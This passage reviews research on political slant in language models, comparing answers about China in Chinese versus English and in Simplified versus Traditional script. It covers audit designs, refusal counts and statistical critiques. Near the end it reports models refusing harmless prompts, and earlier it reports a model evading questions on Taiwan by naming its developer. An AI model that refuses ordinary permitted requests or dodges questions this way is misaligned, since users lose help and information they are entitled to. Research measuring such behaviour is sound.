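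Particular facts about a dispute are easier to check. For example, a researcher could see whether an answer mentions the 2016 arbitration ruling against China's maritime claims. If a model described the ruling in English but regularly left it out in Chinese, that would be an omission, regardless of how it answered questions about who owns the islands.

### Direct tests on censored subjects

Few studies score answers about censored events in this way, fact by fact and in more than one language. The claim that censorship deprives models of facts has therefore been tested much less than the claim that state media makes their tone more favourable. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) comes closest. It examines how models describe political figures when questioned in English, Chinese, Russian and several other languages, and records which indicators related to human rights, development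 and crime the descriptions omit. However, it covers people rather than censored events. A short description also has to leave most things out, so an omission is weaker evidence of a gap in the model's knowledge than a wrong answer to a direct question.

Other researchers have assembled facts that could support a more direct test. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses a language model to extract individual claims about subjects that Chinese models censor. Each claim must be a single statement that makes sense on its own, with any necessary dates and places, so that an evaluator can mark it as present or absent in an answer. The claims are used to audit what Chinese models reveal or hide, and those models may withhold a fact because their developers trained them to. The same kind of list could be used to test models built elsewhere, in both Simplified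 Chinese and English.

*Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) compares the probabilities that a model assigns to true and false statements about 31 facts on eight subjects that are sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party. The false statements follow the official line, for example that the 1989 protests ended in successful negotiations. An 8-billion-parameter model assigned a much higher probability to the true statement that the government had sent soldiers against civilian protesters in Tiananmen Square than to a false alternative. But it assigned a lower probability to the true statement that China censors discussion of the massacre than to a false one.

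One would expect that pattern if text about censorship were scarcer than text about the massacre itself. However, the researchers classed the statement about censorship as provocative and the one about soldiers as neutral, so the wording may have affected the model's response. Testing the same statements in Chinese and English, alongside equally provocative ones about other governments, would help show whether the model lacks the fact or avoids stating it.

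## Comparing answers about China in Chinese and in English

Researchers usually test whether commercial models favour Beijing with a paired audit, in which they ask a model the same question in Chinese and in English and compare how the answers portray China. A model draws most heavily on text in the language of the question, so if Chinese text has slanted it towards Beijing, its Chinese answer should generally be the more favourable one.

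Waight and colleagues translated every answer into the other language and showed judges each pair entirely in English or entirely in Chinese, because a judge who knows which answer was in Chinese may expect it to be friendlier. Only the answer to the Chinese question is a translation in an English pair, and only the answer to the English question is in a Chinese pair. A judge who prefers fluent text will therefore favour a different answer in each pair, so the preference should roughly cancel out. Translation can still change an answer's tone, since *xuanchuan* may become either "publicity" or "propaganda" in English. A judge who recognises translated text could also work out an answer's original language.

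### Nine raters and a set of control questions

In November 2023 the researchers put 261 questions to GPT-3.5 in both Chinese and English, 70 about China and 191 about other countries. They filled question templates, such as whether a leader is a dictator or an institution is a "rubber stamp", with different names, so the model had to assess Joe Biden and the German parliament in the same words as Xi Jinping and the Politburo. Nine research assistants, all fluent in Chinese, then chose the answer that reflected more positively on its subject. They had no written rules for what counted as positive and relied on their own political knowledge. The researchers had publicly registered the design in advance, which made it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

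On the questions about China, an average of 75.3% of raters chose the answer GPT-3.5 had given in Chinese. On the other questions, 52.8% did, about what guessing would produce.

GPT-3.5 might be more polite in Chinese whatever the subject, or the Chinese versions of the templates might sound gentler, so the 75.3% for questions about China is weak evidence on its own. Either effect would also have made the Chinese answers about Biden and the German parliament more favourable. The figure for questions about other countries was 52.8%, and the difference of 22.5 percentage points is a better guide to what is specific to China.

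Even so, the 52.8% average combines two clusters of control questions, one in which most raters chose the Chinese answer and one in which most chose the English answer. A quarter of the control questions (48 of 191) concerned Russia, North Korea or their leaders. If, for illustration, raters chose the Chinese answer 75% of the time for those questions, they must have chosen it only about 45% of the time for the rest. GPT-3.5 may therefore have been warmer in Chinese towards some foreign governments and cooler towards others, which would make the control group less neutral than its average suggests.

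### Larger models and other governments

To cover more models, the researchers replaced the human raters with model judges and wrote a larger set of 828 questions about six countries, including 144 about China. GPT-4o judged the answers of the two OpenAI models, and Claude 3 Opus judged those of the two Anthropic models. A model that judges its own answers may favour its own style, but both answers in each pair came from the same model, so this bias could not favour either answer.

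| Model | Share of comparisons in which the Chinese answer was more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |

The figure for GPT-3.5 is close to the one from the human raters, although the questions were different. Waight and colleagues note that the larger model from each company had the larger gap. Larger models often transfer facts between languages better, which might be expected to narrow the gap. But this is only two comparisons, and GPT-4o is also newer than GPT-3.5. A larger model may also just be more consistent. If a model's answers vary a lot from one run to the next, the English answer will sometimes be more favorable by chance, which moves the percentage towards 50. A more consistent model with the same average slant would therefore score higher.

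Chinese answers were also often more favourable to Russia and North Korea, with figures between 53.5% and 77.8%. There was no clear pattern for the United States and Britain. Waight and colleagues note that Chinese state media help to justify authoritarian governments elsewhere, which could explain the more favourable answers. But their training experiment gives that explanation little support, because scripted news changed Llama 2's answers about Russia and North Korea much less than its answers about China. Other Chinese text may be responsible, or the English answers may reflect particularly harsh English coverage of both countries.

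Model judges make mistakes, and mistakes that lean one way would distort the percentages. The researchers corrected for this with design-based supervised learning. Three research assistants labelled a random sample of the pairs, and their majority vote served as the correct label. The method adjusts the overall result according to how the judge's labels differ from the human labels in the sample. Suppose a judge chooses the Chinese answer in 80 of 100 pairs, and people check a random 20 of the 100. In those 20, the judge chose the Chinese answer 16 times, but the people choose it only 14 times. The judge's figure for the sample was 10 percentage points too high, so the estimate for all 100 pairs falls from 80% to 70%. The margin of error must also allow for the small number of pairs that people checked.

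In the actual audit, the corrected results were similar to the originals, so the judges' quirks probably did not create the gap. However, this kind of correction cannot remove a bias that the human labellers share.

### Questions from real users

Few people ask a chatbot whether the Politburo is a rubber stamp, so Waight and colleagues looked for the questions people do ask in WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from people who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats. Of the 122,958 conversations in Chinese, 21,557 contained a keyword such as a leader's name or "economy" in the first message. The researchers read a random 1,003 of these and found 98 about Chinese politics. At that rate, about 2,106 of the 21,557 would be about Chinese politics, or 1.7% of all the conversations in Chinese.

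Nearly half of the 98 users (46) wanted the chatbot to write something, often a school essay or a document for work, and another 18 wanted help with proofreading, translating or summarising. Only 29 asked for information or an opinion, or about one Chinese conversation in 200. WildChat's users don't represent the general public, and some account for many conversations. This writing still matters, because any slant in it may reach teachers and colleagues who never used the chatbot.

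The researchers then repeated the audit with real questions that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, 822 from WildChat and 130 from the Chinese question-and-answer sites Baidu Zhidao and Zhihu. All four models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese, so the gap does not depend on the researchers' own templates. But the researchers had no matching set of users' questions about other countries, so they could not subtract a general difference between a model's Chinese and English answers. Some users also wrote in official language, as in a message about the significance of advancing the nation's "great rejuvenation" through "Chinese-style modernization". Such wording invites a favourable answer in any language, which probably makes the gap smaller.

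### The same audit on newer models

According to Good Authority, the study spent almost a year and a half in peer review, and by the time it appeared the companies had essentially retired the models it tested. The researchers therefore put the same 828 questions to nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. *Model Audit*, the page that presents the results, reports that all nine were still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The gap has therefore persisted across several generations of models.

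The new percentages are not directly comparable with the old ones. A panel of six model judges from five companies, one of them Chinese, replaced the single judge. The researchers also now drop every question that a model refused in either language. Judges usually rate a real answer above a refusal, so including those questions would make a model that refuses in one language look less favourable in that language even if its tone were the same in both. Dropping them is reasonable for a measure of tone, but it excludes 23.8% of the questions from Gemini 3.1 Pro's result.

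A small gap between languages does not mean that a model is neutral. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, gave the more favourable answer in Chinese only 59% of the time, because its English answers already strongly favoured China. In *Cross-Model Audit*, the researchers therefore placed the Chinese and English answers of all nine models on one scale, using a standard method for ranking competitors called the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each combination of model and language a strength *s*, calculated from all the comparisons, such that

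probability that judges find *i* more favourable than *j* = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

If model A has a strength of 4 in Chinese and 1 in English, judges will find its Chinese answers more favourable than its English ones 4 / (4 + 1) = 80% of the time. For model B, with strengths of 12 in Chinese and 10 in English, the figure is only 12 / (12 + 10), or about 55%. An ordinary paired audit would therefore make A look more slanted, even though judges would find B's English answers more favourable than A's Chinese ones 10 / (10 + 4), or about 71%, of the time. Paired audits are better at detecting an influence that differs by language than at finding the most slanted model.

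### Telling a position from a habit of agreeing

Chatbots tend to agree with whatever a user states. If one agrees more readily in Chinese, this would look like a political slant in an audit made up of statements that flatter China. To avoid this problem, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) paired every statement with its reverse in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*. One statement was that a formal American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability in the Taiwan Strait than to undermine it, and its reverse swapped "preserve" and "undermine". The models had to choose between "strongly agree", "agree", "disagree" and "strongly disagree".

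The researchers scored each response from −2, most favourable to China, to +2, most favourable to the United States. Agreeing with the original statement about Taiwan scores +1, and agreeing with its reverse scores −1. If *a* is the score on the original and *r* the score on the reverse, then

net position = (a + r) / 2

swing = |a − r| / 2

A model that agrees with both statements has a net position of 0 and a swing of 1, so it tends to agree but favors neither side. A model that agrees with the original and strongly disagrees with the reverse scores +1 and +2, which gives a net position of 1.5, clearly on the American side, and a swing of 0.5.

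The questions covered seven subjects, including Taiwan, Xinjiang, trade and the dollar. Guey and colleagues asked 11 models each version 64 times in each language and collected 19,712 responses. All 11 models gave answers more favourable to China in Mandarin than in English. The average difference was 0.84 points on the four-point range, and individual models ranged from 0.49 to 1.32. The current version of the study tests models from 2026, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it supports the finding that the gap persists in newer models.

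The researchers also asked the questions in Portuguese, the language of neither side. Answers shifted towards China by only 0.12 points on average, so switching from English to another language explains little of the shift in Mandarin. Language mattered about as much as where the developer was based. Models from Chinese companies were on average 0.87 points closer to China's side than models from American companies, and the effects of language and developer location were roughly additive. An American model in Mandarin can therefore end up in about the same position as a Chinese model in English.

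An answer that moves away from Washington counts the same in these scores as one that moves towards Beijing, so the scores measure something slightly different from favourability towards the Chinese government. On the role of the dollar, even the American models were on China's side of the scale, at −1.02. With only seven questions, one unusual subject also strongly affects the average. Guey and colleagues consider their results consistent with an effect of training data, but they describe the link as an association because they did not change any model's training data.

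### Audits that infer a cause

In one of the first studies of this kind, Zhou and Zhang (2024) asked GPT models the same questions in English and Simplified Chinese about political issues in China and in the United States. The answers differed between the two languages more often for Chinese issues than for American ones, in both content and sentiment. Like the control questions in later work, the American issues make it harder to blame the difference on general weakness in one language. Zhou and Zhang suggested that Chinese censorship and tensions between the two countries might have influenced the models, but they could not check this against OpenAI's training data.

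A more recent audit makes a stronger claim on less evidence. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan in English and Traditional Chinese. The questions included whether Taiwan is a country and who governs it. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, passed only answers that acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty and avoided listed phrases associated with Beijing. The list includes "One China principle", so an accurate account of Beijing's position could fail for using that phrase. The scores therefore measure agreement with a political position as well as the absence of propaganda.

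Ko reports language bias in 15 of the 17 models, but the published scores differ between languages for only 12. The other five passed the same questions in both languages. Of the 11 American and French models, six did worse in Chinese, two did worse in English and three did equally well, and no model's scores differed by more than two questions. If language made no difference, eight models with unequal scores would split six to two or more unevenly about 29% of the time.

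Ko tested the five largest gaps for statistical significance, and only DeepSeek Chat's passed. Chance alone would produce a gap that large 4.6% of the time. The model did better in Chinese than in English, the opposite of what censored Chinese text should cause. The result is also doubtful, because only four of the model's results changed with the language, and Ko used an approximation that works poorly for such small numbers. An exact calculation raises the probability to 12.5%.

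Ko attributes the lower Chinese scores of some Western models to training data contaminated with the party's views. Ko's evidence is that their failed answers in Chinese more often described the matter from the perspective of the People's Republic. That is compatible with contamination, but Ko neither searched any training data nor compared models trained on different text. Ko also suggests, but did not test, causes that do not involve censoring the web. An international standard for place codes lists Taiwan as a province of China, and airline and hotel websites copy it. Taiwan's strict copyright law may also keep local writing out of training data.

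Two models, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5.2, passed every question in both languages. This is consistent with the tests on newer models by Waight and colleagues, since two answers can both avoid a list of phrases while one is still noticeably warmer towards Beijing.

### Whether Chinese speakers simply write differently about China

Waight and colleagues acknowledge that Chinese-language text might be more favourable to China than English-language text even without state influence. People often write more warmly about their own country, and much English-language writing about China comes from outsiders, many of them critical. A model trained on both could therefore answer differently in the two languages even if the Chinese government had never censored anything.

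The control questions cannot rule out ordinary patriotism, which would also make a model's Chinese answers about China more favorable and leave its answers about Germany unchanged. The Portuguese test helps with the narrower question of whether the English answers are the unusual ones. Portuguese and English answers were similar, while Mandarin answers differed from both. But a model trained mostly on English may answer a Portuguese question largely from what it learned in English, so the Portuguese and English answers are not really independent evidence.

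A model might also adapt its answers to the user's apparent background. Someone who writes in Simplified Chinese probably comes from mainland China, and a chatbot that tends to flatter users may side with that person's country. The reversed statements used by Guey and colleagues control for a tendency to agree with any statement, but they would not control for this one. An auditor could test for it by asking the questions in English and mentioning that the user lives in Beijing.

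Developers' own choices are a less likely explanation for the gap. They do affect what models say about politics. When *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* compared American models' assessments of political figures, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok were at opposite extremes. But a paired audit compares the same model's answers in two languages, and a developer's general outlook should affect both. That outlook would produce a gap only if post-training had worked differently in the two languages, for example because most of it was in English.

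Patriotism and state control are also hard to separate in principle. What people in China write about their government depends partly on what they have been allowed to read and what they can safely say. Some of the warmth toward the government in unscripted Chinese text may therefore be an indirect effect of censorship, even if no official wrote or deleted any of it.

Comparing subjects within China would be more informative than adding more foreign countries, because the state controls some subjects much more tightly than others. If answers in Chinese were more favourable than answers in English about the Politburo but not about the national soccer team, patriotism would be a poor explanation for the difference. The questions in these audits were almost entirely about politics, so their results don't allow that comparison.

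For now, the experiment with Llama 2 provides stronger evidence about the cause than the audits do, because it compared different kinds of Chinese text with one another. Commercial models behave as that experiment would predict. Waight and colleagues argue that state control of the media best explains the combined results of their studies, but they concede that each study's results alone could have other explanations.

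## Hedging and refusal in Simplified and Traditional Chinese

Translation complicates any comparison between Chinese and English, because two versions of a question rarely match exactly. Ahmed and colleagues avoided most of this problem by asking models the same questions in Simplified and Traditional characters, with identical words and grammar, so a difference in the answers cannot come from a clumsy or impolite translation.

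A smaller problem is that Simplified and Traditional characters do not match one to one. For example, "hair" and "to send out" have separate Traditional characters but share a Simplified one. The researchers therefore translated subjects written in English into Traditional characters first and then converted that version to Simplified, which loses less information than the reverse. Another problem is that people in Taiwan and on the mainland use different words for some things, such as a computer mouse, and converting the characters does not change the word.

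The comparison also misses any influence that affects both scripts equally. Scripted news made Llama 2's answers more favourable to China in Traditional characters too, so the gap between the scripts probably understates the total effect of state controls.

Ahmed and Knockel introduced the method in a 2024 pilot. They had planned to measure how changing one word in a sentence affected the sentence's probability, but OpenAI stopped providing the necessary figures, so they designed a test that needs only a model's answers. In the pilot's sample questions, the Simplified answers tended to skip over human rights and territorial disputes. The Simplified answer about Tiananmen Square included the 1989 student protests in a list of events there, while the Traditional answer added that the authorities had used troops against the demonstrators and caused many casualties.

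### Seven models and 1,638 subjects

In the full study, the researchers tested seven models between November 2024 and January 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2. Every prompt asked the model to talk about a subject without saying what to cover. They preferred these open requests to multiple-choice questions, which reveal little about what a model would say in ordinary use.

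They took 582 subjects from lists of keywords that Chinese services censor. These were 206 terms critical of the government or criticised by it, 130 that support it (such as Xi Jinping's name, which censors restrict to prevent negative discussion), 149 sexual terms and 97 others, such as "marijuana". Another 500 were names drawn at random from an American government commission's database of Chinese political prisoners. The researchers chose 65 more subjects themselves, from politics, religion and the United States. As a control, they used 491 random nouns with no political meaning. They asked about each subject ten times in each script, because a model's answers vary.

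They then compared the two scripts by how often a model refused, how neutral its tone was, how closely its answers resembled text from a censored encyclopedia, and how strongly it associated the subjects with positive or negative adjectives.

### More refusals in Traditional characters

If censored text makes models evasive, they should refuse more often in Simplified Chinese. Overall, they refused more often in Traditional.

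| Model | Refusals, Traditional | Refusals, Simplified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 524 | 726 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 282 | 220 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4,392 | 2,665 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 677 | 905 |
| Llama 3.2 | 267 | 237 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1,511 | 1,078 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2,182 | 2,019 |
| Total | 9,835 | 7,850 |

Gemini 1.5 Flash accounts for 1,727 of the 1,985 extra refusals in Traditional Chinese. Without it, the totals are nearly even, at 5,443 in Traditional and 5,185 in Simplified. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused more often in Simplified.

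Ahmed and colleagues count a significant difference between the scripts in either direction as potential evidence of censorship bias, because it may reflect uneven safety training. Six of the seven models meet this criterion, but four of those six refused more often in Traditional. Uneven safety training is also a different cause from censored text. Because the criterion counts differences in either direction, it can show that a model responds differently to the two scripts, but it cannot support a theory that predicts more refusals in Simplified.

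A more complicated explanation for the extra refusals in Traditional Chinese is that a model may learn from uncensored discussion that a subject is controversial, and so become more cautious about it. The refusal counts are not enough to test this, and the largest category of refusals was sexual terms, which Western developers also train their models to avoid.

The refusal counts also combine different kinds of response. The researchers' program identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" and "I'm sorry", and for the word "obscene". It would probably have counted a model's honest apology for knowing nothing about an obscure prisoner as a refusal. Google's system sometimes returned an error message instead of an answer, and the researchers counted these as refusals too.

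Most subjects that led to refusals did so in both scripts. Across all the models, 767 subjects led to at least one refusal in each script, 238 only in Traditional and 127 only in Simplified. The subject therefore seems to have mattered more than the script.

The significance tests also treat the ten answers about each subject as independent, which makes differences look more certain than they are. Suppose a model always refuses questions about five subjects in Traditional and about two different subjects in Simplified. That is 50 refusals against 20, and chance would produce a difference at least that large less than 0.1% of the time. If each subject is counted once instead, the difference is five against two, and chance would produce one at least that large about 45% of the time.

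### Neutral tone

To measure tone, the researchers removed the refusals and used a small language model to give each remaining answer a positive, a negative and a neutral score. They then calculated

opinion = positive score + negative score

A lower opinion score means a more neutral answer. For sensitive subjects, every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a lower average score in Simplified than in Traditional Chinese. The difference was statistically significant for GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku. This is the study's main evidence that models hedge more in Simplified Chinese.

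But the formula adds positive and negative scores together, so it counts praise and criticism alike. Suppose a Simplified answer flatters the Communist Party and scores 0.80 positive and 0.05 negative, while a Traditional answer criticises it mildly and scores 0.05 positive and 0.45 negative. The opinion scores are 0.85 and 0.50, so the flattering answer looks like evidence against censorship bias. ChatGPT gave similar answers in one of the paper's examples. In Simplified characters, it wrote that the party seeks happiness for the Chinese people and that its leaders are widely respected. Its Traditional answer mentioned criticism over human rights and freedom of speech.

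The separate positive and negative scores avoid this problem. All six models other than Claude 3.5 Sonnet were more positive in Simplified, and more negative in Traditional, about subjects that support the government. They were also more positive about dissidents in Traditional. This pattern fits censorship better than it fits a general difference in neutrality, because the direction of the difference changes with the subject. However, the scores measure favourability rather than hedging, and a neutral answer is not always a hedge, since a plain list of dates and casualties could score as neutral and still answer the question fully.

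### Resemblance to a censored encyclopedia

For the third measure, the researchers trained a program called CensorshipDetector to tell 587,819 Baidu Baike articles apart from Chinese Wikipedia articles. It classified encyclopedia articles it had not seen almost perfectly. It also labelled 93% of 3,007 articles from Chinese state media as censored and 87% of 2,032 articles from the Chinese edition of the *New York Times* as uncensored.

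The news test shows that the program learned more than the house styles of two encyclopedias. But state media and the *New York Times* also differ in vocabulary, subject and point of view, so the program may partly recognise mainland writing in general, whether or not censorship affected it. The researchers converted all Traditional answers to Simplified before the test, but the program could still have recognised those answers by their Taiwanese words.

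The program labelled significantly more answers as censored in Simplified than in Traditional Chinese for GPT-4o, both Gemini models and Llama 3.2. For the Claude models, it labelled almost none of the Simplified answers as censored, but a substantial share of the Traditional ones. It is more likely that the program was responding to some feature of Claude's style that has little to do with censorship than that censorship had affected Claude mainly in the script of Taiwan and Hong Kong. The same could be true of its results for other models.

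For the fourth measure, the researchers trained separate embeddings on each model's answers in each script and measured how close the subjects were to 70 positive and 70 negative adjectives. They expected the subjects to be closer to these adjectives in Traditional Chinese, as a sign of more opinionated answers. This was true of GPT-4o and both Claude models.

The next table shows which models had significant results in the predicted direction on the last three measures. "Also nouns" means the model had a significant result for the neutral nouns too.

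| Model | Simplified more neutral | Simplified closer to Baidu Baike | Fewer associations with adjectives in Simplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes, also nouns | yes | yes |
| GPT-4o Mini | yes | no | no |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | yes, also nouns | yes | no |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | no | yes | no |
| Llama 3.2 | no | yes, also nouns | no |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | yes | no | yes, also nouns |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no | no | yes, also nouns |

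Eleven of the 21 results in the table are positive. Seven others, which the paper lists as "no evidence" of censorship bias, are strong evidence against its prediction. For these three measures, the researchers used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. Such a test gives a p-value, the probability that chance would produce a result at least as far in that direction if the script made no difference. A value near 0 supports the prediction, and a value near 1 means that the difference went the other way. The seven results with p-values that rounded to 1.0 were both Claude models on resemblance to Baidu Baike, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on neutral tone, and four models on the embeddings.

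### Differences that also appear with ordinary nouns

Censors have no reason to interfere with ordinary nouns, so a difference between the scripts for these nouns must usually have a cause other than censorship. The researchers ran 28 tests, including those for refusals, on the sensitive subjects, four for each model, and 17 were significant. The same tests on the nouns gave eight significant results, when one or two would be expected by chance.

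Ahmed and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests. They argue that a correction is meant for when a few results out of many are significant, whereas most of theirs were. Most of the results do survive a simple correction, so luck explains little in either group. Dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by 28 gives about 0.0018, and 13 of the 17 results for sensitive subjects still pass, as do five of the eight for nouns.

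The results for nouns are a more serious problem. Six of the 17 significant results came from a model and a measure that also gave a significant result for nouns. Another five concern refusals, where a difference in either direction counts. The remaining six fit the theory and have no counterpart among the nouns: the more neutral tone of GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the resemblance to Baidu Baike in GPT-4o and both Gemini models, and GPT-4o's embeddings. Even these may not be specific to sensitive subjects, because there were fewer than half as many nouns, which makes a difference of the same size harder to detect. The researchers would need to test whether the gap between the scripts was larger for sensitive subjects than for nouns, not just whether it was significant in one group and not in the other.

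Using ordinary nouns as a control also cannot rule out uneven safety training as the cause of the gap between scripts. If a developer trained a model to avoid sexual content more thoroughly in one script, the gap would appear for sexual terms but not for ordinary nouns. Equally sensitive subjects that China does not censor would have been a better control.

To separate the script of the question from the script of the answer, the researchers ran a second version of the experiment in which they asked in English and told the model to reply in Simplified or Traditional characters. In this version, 15 of the 28 tests were significant for sensitive subjects and 13 for nouns, which is little evidence of an effect specific to censored subjects. Llama 3.2 failed to use Chinese characters in 975 of the answers meant to be in Traditional, often writing Chinese in the Latin alphabet instead, but in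 only 22 of those meant to be in Simplified.

Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove a cause without knowing the training data. They say that cultural differences between the places that use each script, or the amount of text available in each, could also explain the results. They still think the larger number of differences on sensitive subjects favours censorship as the explanation. They add that the cause matters less to users than the difference in answers. That is reasonable for users, but a developer who wants to fix the problem has to know whether it came from the corpus or from safety training.

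### Why the Claude results seem to conflict

Ahmed and colleagues write that Anthropic's models seemed the least affected, but Waight and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus had the largest gap of the four models in their main audit. The two studies tested different Claude models and measured different things.

Waight and colleagues compared Chinese with English, while Ahmed and colleagues compared Simplified with Traditional Chinese. Suppose a model's favourability towards Beijing, on a scale from 0 to 10, is 7 in both Chinese scripts and 3 in English. Waight's comparison would find a gap of four points, and Ahmed's would find none. This result is quite possible if most of what a model has learned from Chinese text carries over between the two scripts.

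The studies also differ in which answers they treat as signs of influence. Waight and colleagues' judges looked for the answer that portrayed China more positively, so warm praise would be one such sign. Ahmed and colleagues used an opinion score that would count warm praise in Simplified Chinese as evidence against influence.

The claim that Anthropic's models were the least affected is doubtful. In the paper's summary of eight results per model, covering Chinese and English prompts, Llama 3.2 has three positive results, Claude 3.5 Haiku has four and Claude 3.5 Sonnet has five. The claim seems to rest mainly on the measure of resemblance to Baidu Baike, where the Claude models' results were reversed.

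### Fruit, computer mice and job applicants

A model can treat the two scripts differently for reasons unrelated to politics. In *Characterizing Bias*, Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2025) asked 11 models to name 110 things from their definitions. Each thing, such as the pineapple or the computer mouse, has different names in Taiwan and on the mainland. An answer counted as correct if it used the mainland word for a question in Simplified characters or the Taiwanese word for a question in Traditional.

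All but one of the models were significantly more often correct in Simplified. Their most revealing mistake was to identify the right item but use the other region's word for it. On average, models did this repeatedly for 37.5 of the 110 terms in Traditional, but for only 4.4 in Simplified. Even Taiwan-LLM, which was trained mainly on Traditional Chinese, made this mistake more often in Traditional. The researchers searched nine collections of Chinese text and found that the Taiwanese words most often replaced were relatively rare, even in the Traditional collections. Too little text is enough to explain this bias, without any censorship of words such as "pineapple".

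The same researchers then asked the models to choose the best-qualified employee from a list of ten mainland and ten Taiwanese names, with no other information. This time, most models preferred the Taiwanese names. The popularity of the names did not explain the preference, gender did not fully explain it, and the choice of characters explained part of it. Models that gave reasons praised some Taiwanese names for suggesting talent or wisdom, and some of the characters they mentioned did not occur in any of the mainland names.

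The script itself also had an effect. When the list contained only names that differed between the two regions in script alone, most models preferred the Simplified versions. Lyu and colleagues suggest that tokenization may be part of the reason. Most of the models split names into more tokens in Traditional than in Simplified, which may make the Traditional versions harder to interpret.

Models also gave valid names at different rates in the two scripts. Breeze, a model made for Traditional Chinese, gave a valid name least often when the question was in Simplified. ChatGLM-2, from mainland China, did so least often when it was in Traditional. Invalid answers included mistakes such as picking several names, so the rate of invalid answers is not a refusal rate. But the results show that a change of script can affect whether a model gives a usable answer, even when the question is not a target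 of censorship.

### One sentence about Taiwan

None of these causes easily explains a gap that appears only on a politically sensitive subject. Ko's earlier audit of answers about Taiwan used only Traditional characters, but Ko predicted that Simplified characters would bring models closer to Beijing's position. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) tested this prediction on Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, an open-weight model from the American company NVIDIA. The model judged whether statements were true. A program converted each statement from Traditional to Simplified character by character, without changing any words.

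The model accepted the statement that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China with a probability of 0.91 in Simplified, 0.06 in Traditional and 0.03 in English. To check whether this was typical, Ko used pairs of opposing statements and calculated

score = P(yes to the statement on Taiwan's side) − P(yes to the statement on Beijing's side)

A score of +1 means the model always accepts Taiwan's side and rejects Beijing's, and −1 means the reverse. Over 16 pairs about sovereignty, the average was +0.58 in Traditional, +0.57 in English and +0.05 in Simplified. The gap was smaller for three pairs about the 1989 crackdown, which averaged +0.34 in Traditional and +0.20 in Simplified. Three similar pairs about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea averaged +0.96 in Traditional and +0.94 in Simplified.

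The last result rules out a general weakness in Simplified Chinese, though the statements were easy. Hardly anyone disputes that Japan is a country, so a gap between the scripts was unlikely to appear. A stricter control would have used a territory that two other governments both claim.

When Ko replaced "Taiwan" with "the Republic of China (Taiwan)", the probability in Simplified fell from 0.91 to 0.23. Beijing's supporters seldom use that name, so the model may associate it with a different body of text. Ko also searched 740,000 Chinese web documents and found that Simplified passages about Taiwan used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often as Traditional ones. Both findings are consistent with influence from web text. But NVIDIA also reports using post-training data generated by models from Chinese developers, and such data can pass a slant from one model to another.

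Only one of the model's 243 answers to open questions was a refusal, so counting refusals would not have revealed the gap. When asked in Chinese whether it supported Taiwan's independence, the model avoided the question in four of six cases by saying only that it was a language model trained by NVIDIA's researchers. It wrote this sentence in Simplified characters even when the question was in Traditional, and never used it in English. Because the sentence names the company, Ko thinks it most likely comes from NVIDIA's own post-training data. An evasion that appears only in Chinese can therefore come from the developer rather than the Chinese web.

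### How much models hedge on ordinary questions

Before attributing hedging to censorship, a researcher needs to know how much a model hedges in each language on non-political questions. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou measured this with 7,494 exam questions in five languages in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025). They told models to express their confidence in words and gave them ten examples, half confident and half uncertain. Human raters then sorted GPT-4o's expressions into weak, moderate and strong certainty.

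GPT-4o used strong expressions in 80% of its Mandarin answers, compared with 42% in English. In Japanese, 59% of its expressions were weak, such as "I think". These differences broadly match what linguists have found about how speakers of each language write. The stronger wording in Mandarin does not reflect greater knowledge, since GPT-4o answered 76% of questions correctly in Mandarin and 81% in English. Its strongly worded answers were wrong 18% of the time in Mandarin and 11% in English.

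If GPT-4o hedged equally in Chinese and English on a political question, its Chinese answer would therefore be more cautious than usual for Chinese, and an auditor who expected equal hedging would miss this. But Rathi and colleagues asked the model for these expressions, so their figures do not show how often it hedges without prompting. They also did not compare Simplified with Traditional.

In *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026), models rated how difficult texts were to read and stated their confidence, which averaged 0.81 for English texts and 0.77 for texts in other languages. Llama 70B was less confident about articles from a French children's encyclopedia than about those from its English counterpart, although it rated the French ones more accurately. The researchers suggest that having less training text makes models underconfident. If that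 also applies to scripts, models should hedge more in Traditional Chinese, which has less text online than Simplified. The more neutral tone that Ahmed and colleagues found in Simplified would then need a different explanation, though a neutral tone is not the same as low confidence.

Refusals also vary by language even when censorship isn't involved. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 harmless prompts about groups of people in English and none in Swahili, while Gemini refused none in either. The researchers think GPT-5.2 had learned to react to particular English words, because developers do most safety training in English. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models wrongly refused to rewrite hateful text in inoffensive language much less often in Chinese than in Spanish.

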